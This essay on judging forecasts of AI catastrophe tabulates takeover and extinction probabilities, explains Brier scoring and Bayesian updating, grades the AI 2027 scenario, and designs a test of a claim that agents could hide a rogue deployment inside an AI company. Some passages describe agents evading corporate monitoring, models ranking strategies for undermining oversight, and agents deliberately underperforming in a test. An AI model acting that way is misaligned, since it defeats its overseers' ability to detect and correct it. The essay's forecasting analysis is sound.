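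Dellinger quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, as estimating a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year, problems with misaligned AI will keep people from living normally. That figure covers people being dead or enslaved, as well as collateral damage such as a major war. The wording of a forecast can matter a lot, as Geoffrey Hinton's figures show. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling 10% a reasonable number for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the "existential threat" was above 50%.

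| Kind of forecast | Who and when | Event and period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 |
| Capability | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely |
| Capability | Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | None stated | About 20% |
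| Capability | Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | None stated | Over 50% |
| Capability | Cotra, August 2026 | Agents able to keep a rogue deployment running in an AI company within six months | None stated | Likely |
| Capability | AI experts, 2025 | "Rapid" progress by the end of 2030 | None | 23% (expected share of the panel) |
| Loss of control | Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year; within three | None | 4%; 15% |
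| Loss of control | Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover within a year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Loss of control | Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover within three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Loss of control or mass death | Shlegeris, November 2026 | Normal life becomes impossible within a year | None | About 20% |
| Loss of control or mass death | AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, within 100 years or with no date | None | Medians of 5% to 10% |
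| Mass death | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100; causes extinction by 2100 | None | About 2%; 0.38% |
| Mass death | AI experts, 2022 | The same | None | 12%; 3% |
| Mass death | Hinton, undated | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | None | 10% |

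## How should forecasts of catastrophe be judged?

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can check how good the forecaster is. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI takeover that way. A reader deciding whether to believe Christiano's 10% for the next year, or the far lower figures that superforecasters gave for the rest of the century, has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the same people predicted other things.

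### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make them useful. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, somebody who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

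The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day has an average squared error of 0.21. A second forecaster says 80% on the three wet days and one dry day, and 10% on the other six. The second forecaster's squared errors are 0.04 three times, 0.64 once and 0.01 six times, for an average of 0.082.

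The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *r*, the score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

This is lowest when *r* equals *q*. A forecaster who privately believes 10% but announces 50% to get attention should expect to lose 0.16.

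Scoring forecasters requires many forecasts with known outcomes. An AI takeover can happen at most once, and it may leave nobody alive or free to score the forecasts. As long as no takeover has happened, lower forecasts always score better. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gave a 1% chance of takeover in a year without one gets 0.0001, and a forecaster who gave 10% gets 0.01, even if the true risk was 10%.

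A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster is reliable about catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. With the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. So somebody could exaggerate one-in-a-million dangers ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record. This matters less for the present dispute, where few of the estimates are near one in a million. But even 1% and 10% are hard to tell apart when we can observe only one outcome.

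### How little a quiet period proves

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a takeover at 10% a year and another at 1%, and you think each is equally likely to be right. A year then passes without a takeover. The first forecaster gave that a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so your belief in the first should become

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% a year and another puts it at 1%, and you initially think each is equally likely to be right. After one year without a catastrophe, the probability that the first forecaster is right falls from 50% to 48%. Your estimate of the yearly risk, which is the average of the two forecasts weighted by how likely each is to be right, falls from 5.5% to 5.3%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the first forecaster would still have a 28% chance of being right, and it would take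 31 years to bring that below 5%.

Bolder forecasts are easier to test. If one person gives a 50% chance of a takeover within three years, another gives 3%, and we consider them equally likely to be right, then three years without a takeover lower the probability that the first was right from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.97), or about 34%. This weakens the first forecast considerably but is far from refuting it.

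Even this calculation is valid only if the forecast's condition was met. Christiano's 50% applies only if development goes as fast as possible, which he doesn't expect. If governments or companies slow it substantially, three years without a catastrophe will not be evidence against his figure, though people who found the forecast absurd will probably feel vindicated.

The absence of a takeover is also only a small part of what people learn in a year. If security staff removed a rogue deployment with great difficulty, that should raise most people's estimates of the risk, even though the year would count as quiet in the calculations above.

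### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be checked much sooner than forecasts of catastrophe, and many already have been. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

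Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize for each, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts. Models reached 94% by September.

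Forecasts about AI's effects on the world were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Of Todd's forecasts, only the one for the leading companies' revenue may prove too high.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and they are less independent than they look. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. Many forecasters, including Todd, assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. That one mistake could explain many separate misses.

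The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a fairer test, because the institute fixed the questions in advance. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on each of four AI tests.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
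| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, and superforecasters much more so. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. They aren't independent, because a general improvement in language models contributed to all four, so the true ratio is much lower.

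Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology, so it would be wrong to conclude that the superforecasters are bad at forecasting. AI progress seems to be a special case. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, yet in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI announced its solution to one that September.

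### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because its predictions have dates.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for that company in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
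| Agents in mid-2025 that can order food or book travel but that few people use | Correct |
| $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August. At 75% of the pace, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. That is a very good result for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction, and better than most cautious forecasts achieved.

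The authors graded their own predictions, but they published each judgment in a spreadsheet and concluded that, overall, they had predicted faster progress than occurred. An outsider now runs the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which uses AI agents to collect evidence on each prediction, and approves every change of status.

Some forecasts have also greatly underestimated the speed of progress. Lifland and colleagues estimate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this a probability below 4%. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November, both expected AI to surpass the best human researchers, a harder milestone, during 2027.

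These forecasters openly change their minds when the evidence changes, as they should, but dates that move by several years in nine months could move again, in either direction. Assuming that everything will happen sooner than forecast would also be too simple a correction. Respondents to the survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* underestimated company revenues by about half, but they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%.

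### Does being right about capabilities make someone right about catastrophe?

The tournament allowed a direct test of whether people who foresaw rapid progress are also more likely to be right about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of existential risk, and the correlations were all close to zero.

This result is only weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant. The resolved questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and the cost of hydrogen, which don't test anyone's view of AI. The participants' accuracy also varied little, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups, so even a real relationship would have been hard to see. But nobody can yet cite the tournament to claim that the better forecasters are on their side.

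A forecast of catastrophe depends on how capable AI systems become, whether powerful systems would turn against people, and whether people could stop them. Someone who correctly forecast scores on the FrontierMath benchmark has earned some trust on the first question, but that forecast doesn't test the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trusting such a person about catastrophe to trusting a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. They are right that skill at one kind of question doesn't automatically carry over to another, but the comparison goes too far because AI capability and AI takeover are much more closely related than elections and aliens.

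A rough calculation shows how much the capability errors could matter. On average, superforecasters had given 9.7% to the four AI results that came true, and experts had given 24.6%. Suppose each group gave the same probability to dangerously capable AI arriving by 2100, and that its arrival is in fact certain. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction would then rise to 0.38 ÷ 0.097, or about 4%, and the experts' 3% would rise to about 12%. The gap between the groups would shrink from a factor of eight to a factor of three. But if superforecasters already took it for granted in 2022 that such AI would exist by 2100, their errors about benchmarks are no reason to raise their estimate.

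*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, hardly moved either side. This supports the view that the participants disagree about more than capabilities.

Evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce because researchers have to wait so long to check them. Philip Tetlock, who began the research on superforecasters and helped run the 2022 tournament, worked with colleagues to check forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. The experts had predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the following five, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy generally declined as the period got longer.

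So expertise can help over decades, at least on some questions. But Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that change slowly, whereas AI changes quickly. The difficulty of a forecast depends mainly on how much can change before its date, and if AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would double nine times in three years. A three-year forecast about AI may be harder than a 25-year forecast about borders. Experts on nuclear weapons could also study several countries that had already built them, but there has been no AI takeover to study.

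Simple rules don't help with forecasting takeovers either. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two such rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Extending the trend would have worked well for AI capabilities, but takeovers have no trend to extend. Assuming no change will give the right forecast every year until a takeover happens.

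### Should governments act on these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and argue that none of them works for forecasts of catastrophe.

One way to justify a forecast of catastrophe is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. This requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one being forecast. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

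The second way is to derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, which no human has ever seen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. No comparable theory covers technology and politics.

That leaves personal judgment backed by a track record, which fails because nobody can measure skill at predicting such an event. The judgments also differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower than that.

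Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. This may well explain who gives high numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong. In Todd's comparison, the people most invested in AI predicted its progress most accurately.

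Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to governments using forecasts of catastrophe to justify policy is partly about legitimacy. A government that bans the open release of AI models, for example, takes something away from the people who would have used them, and owes those people a reason they could accept. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think an expert's guess is such a reason. They don't object to companies or academics using these forecasts.

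*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using rough numbers. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA overruled engineers who had warned against the launch. As with AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. People who manage risks often have to use experts' imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also one of the options they must weigh.

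This reply is right about decisions, because a government that declines to give a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a safety program costs $50 billion and would reduce the risk of a takeover over the next three years by a tenth. Suppose also that the government counts a takeover as a loss of $100 trillion, which is surely too low. The program pays for itself if the risk is above

$50 billion ÷ (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.5%

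A government that turns down the program is judging that the risk is below 0.5%, that the program wouldn't work, or that the program is wrong for some other reason, such as unfairness to those who pay for it. If the government says only that the probabilities are too uncertain, nobody can tell which of these it believes.

The calculation also shows that a government can often manage without a precise number. Here it needs to know only whether the risk is above or below 0.5%, so the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters much more to the decision than the difference between 5% and 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which is sensible for the same reason, but somebody still has to choose the range. Their point about legitimacy also still holds, because a break-even calculation can't determine who should bear the costs or how much freedom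 a government may restrict on contested evidence.

Very low estimates need particular care. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a skeptic's argument puts the risk at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a mistake, and the risk would be 5% if it did. The overall risk is then about 0.26%, or 26 times the skeptic's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same reasoning lowers high estimates, but by a smaller factor. If an argument for a 50% risk has an even chance of being flawed, and the risk would otherwise be 2%, the overall risk is 26%, about half the original figure.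 The possibility of error therefore weakens a confident claim that the danger is negligible far more than it weakens a claim that the danger is large. It doesn't show that the danger is large, since the risks assumed if the arguments are flawed, 5% and 2%, are also guesses.

Officials can also ask for more than a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) urges policymakers to use other tools for handling uncertainty when there is so little evidence. Even asking an expert for a range, and for what observation would move their estimate outside it, would be more informative than most of the figures in circulation.

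### A procedure for testing a forecast

Tetlock and his colleagues suggest that rival camps negotiate in advance which results would count for or against them, and commit to changing their views publicly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments that hold people to account for short-term accuracy while also covering existential risks. Put together, these ideas give a procedure that people could apply to almost any forecast of catastrophe:

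1. Fix the event, the date and the conditions.
2. Split the forecast into steps and give each one a probability.
3. Find short-term questions on which the two sides expect different answers.
4. Agree beforehand how far each answer should move each side.

A forecast that depends on a condition can mislead readers about the condition's effect. Alexander uses elections as an example. If voters turn to the opposition because the economy is bad, the economy may still be bad a year after the opposition wins, even if the new government did it no harm. Forecasts of AI takeover have the same problem. Companies may go at full speed mainly in worlds where their models seem well behaved, and slow down where something has alarmed them. Comparing the risk in the two cases would then understate how much a slowdown helps. Estimating the effect of a slowdown requires comparing the same world with and without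 one.

The Forecasting Research Institute is studying how well AI systems make such judgments by having them forecast what happens in *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Nobody can do that with the real world, so forecasts about the effect of a slowdown will always rest partly on judgment.

### Applying it to Cotra's claim

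*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), published on August 28, predicted that within six months agents would likely be able to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. This forecast is a good test case, and it comes due soon, on February 28, 2027.

The event first needs a tighter definition. METR had already found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments in February and March, so a small one that survives because nobody looks would prove nothing new. A fair definition might require the deployment to run for 30 days under the company's normal monitoring and then survive a week-long search by security staff who suspect it exists. The two sides would also have to decide whether the agents face the company's August defenses or its February ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened their monitoring since the summer, so the claim could fail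 for that reason even if agents are as capable as Cotra expected.

"Likely" also needs a number. At 70%, the claim's Brier score will be 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. At 90%, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.81.

Splitting the claim helps because Cotra forecast only the ability to hide a rogue deployment. Agents with that ability might never try, or might try and never get caught. Waiting to see whether a company announces a rogue deployment is therefore a nearly worthless test. Suppose there is a 70% chance that agents have the ability by the deadline. If they do, suppose there is a 20% chance that they use it and a 30% chance that the company then finds the deployment and says so in time. The public would hear about it in only 6% of the cases where Cotra is right. If the public would never hear of one in the other cases, the lack of an announcement by the end of February should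 lower the 70% to about 69%.

A staged exercise would be much more informative. A company could instruct its best internal agents to set up and hide a deployment in a sealed copy of its systems while its own security staff looked for it. METR has the expertise to judge the result, but Cotra works there, so both sides should agree on at least one other judge. If the agents failed, the result wouldn't be conclusive, because they might have deliberately underperformed.

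Suppose both sides agree that agents would have a 60% chance of passing the exercise if Cotra is right, and a 10% chance of passing even if she is wrong, perhaps because the search was careless. They can then work out in advance how each result should change their beliefs.

| | Belief before the exercise | If the agents pass | If the agents fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who agrees with Cotra | 70% | 93% | 51% |
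| Someone who doubts the claim | 20% | 60% | 10% |

A pass would leave both of them thinking she was probably right, while a failure would lower the believer's confidence to roughly even odds. Either result would change their views far more than another argument about what happened in July.

Forecasts of catastrophe could first be tested on smaller questions. In the spring, David Rein asked the best models at Anthropic to tell effective strategies for undermining the company's monitoring from ineffective ones, and they scored near chance. If a new model got at least 24 of 32 such judgments right, which would happen by guessing only about once in 290 tries, that would be good evidence that agents' main weakness was disappearing. If the newest models still scored around 16, Cotra would have to explain how agents that can't recognize a good plan could carry one out for a month.

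Cotra's January forecast of time horizons soon looked too low, which is some reason to take her seriously on how fast agents improve at software. It is less reason to take her seriously on stealth, because no benchmark in that forecast measured it.

The two sides should also agree now on what a near miss would mean. If progress ran at 75% of the pace Cotra expected, as it did for the forecasts in *AI 2027*, the ability would take eight months instead of six and arrive at the end of April. Her claim would still have been false at its deadline and should be scored as false. But a company that had relaxed its security on March 1 because the deadline had passed would have made a serious mistake.
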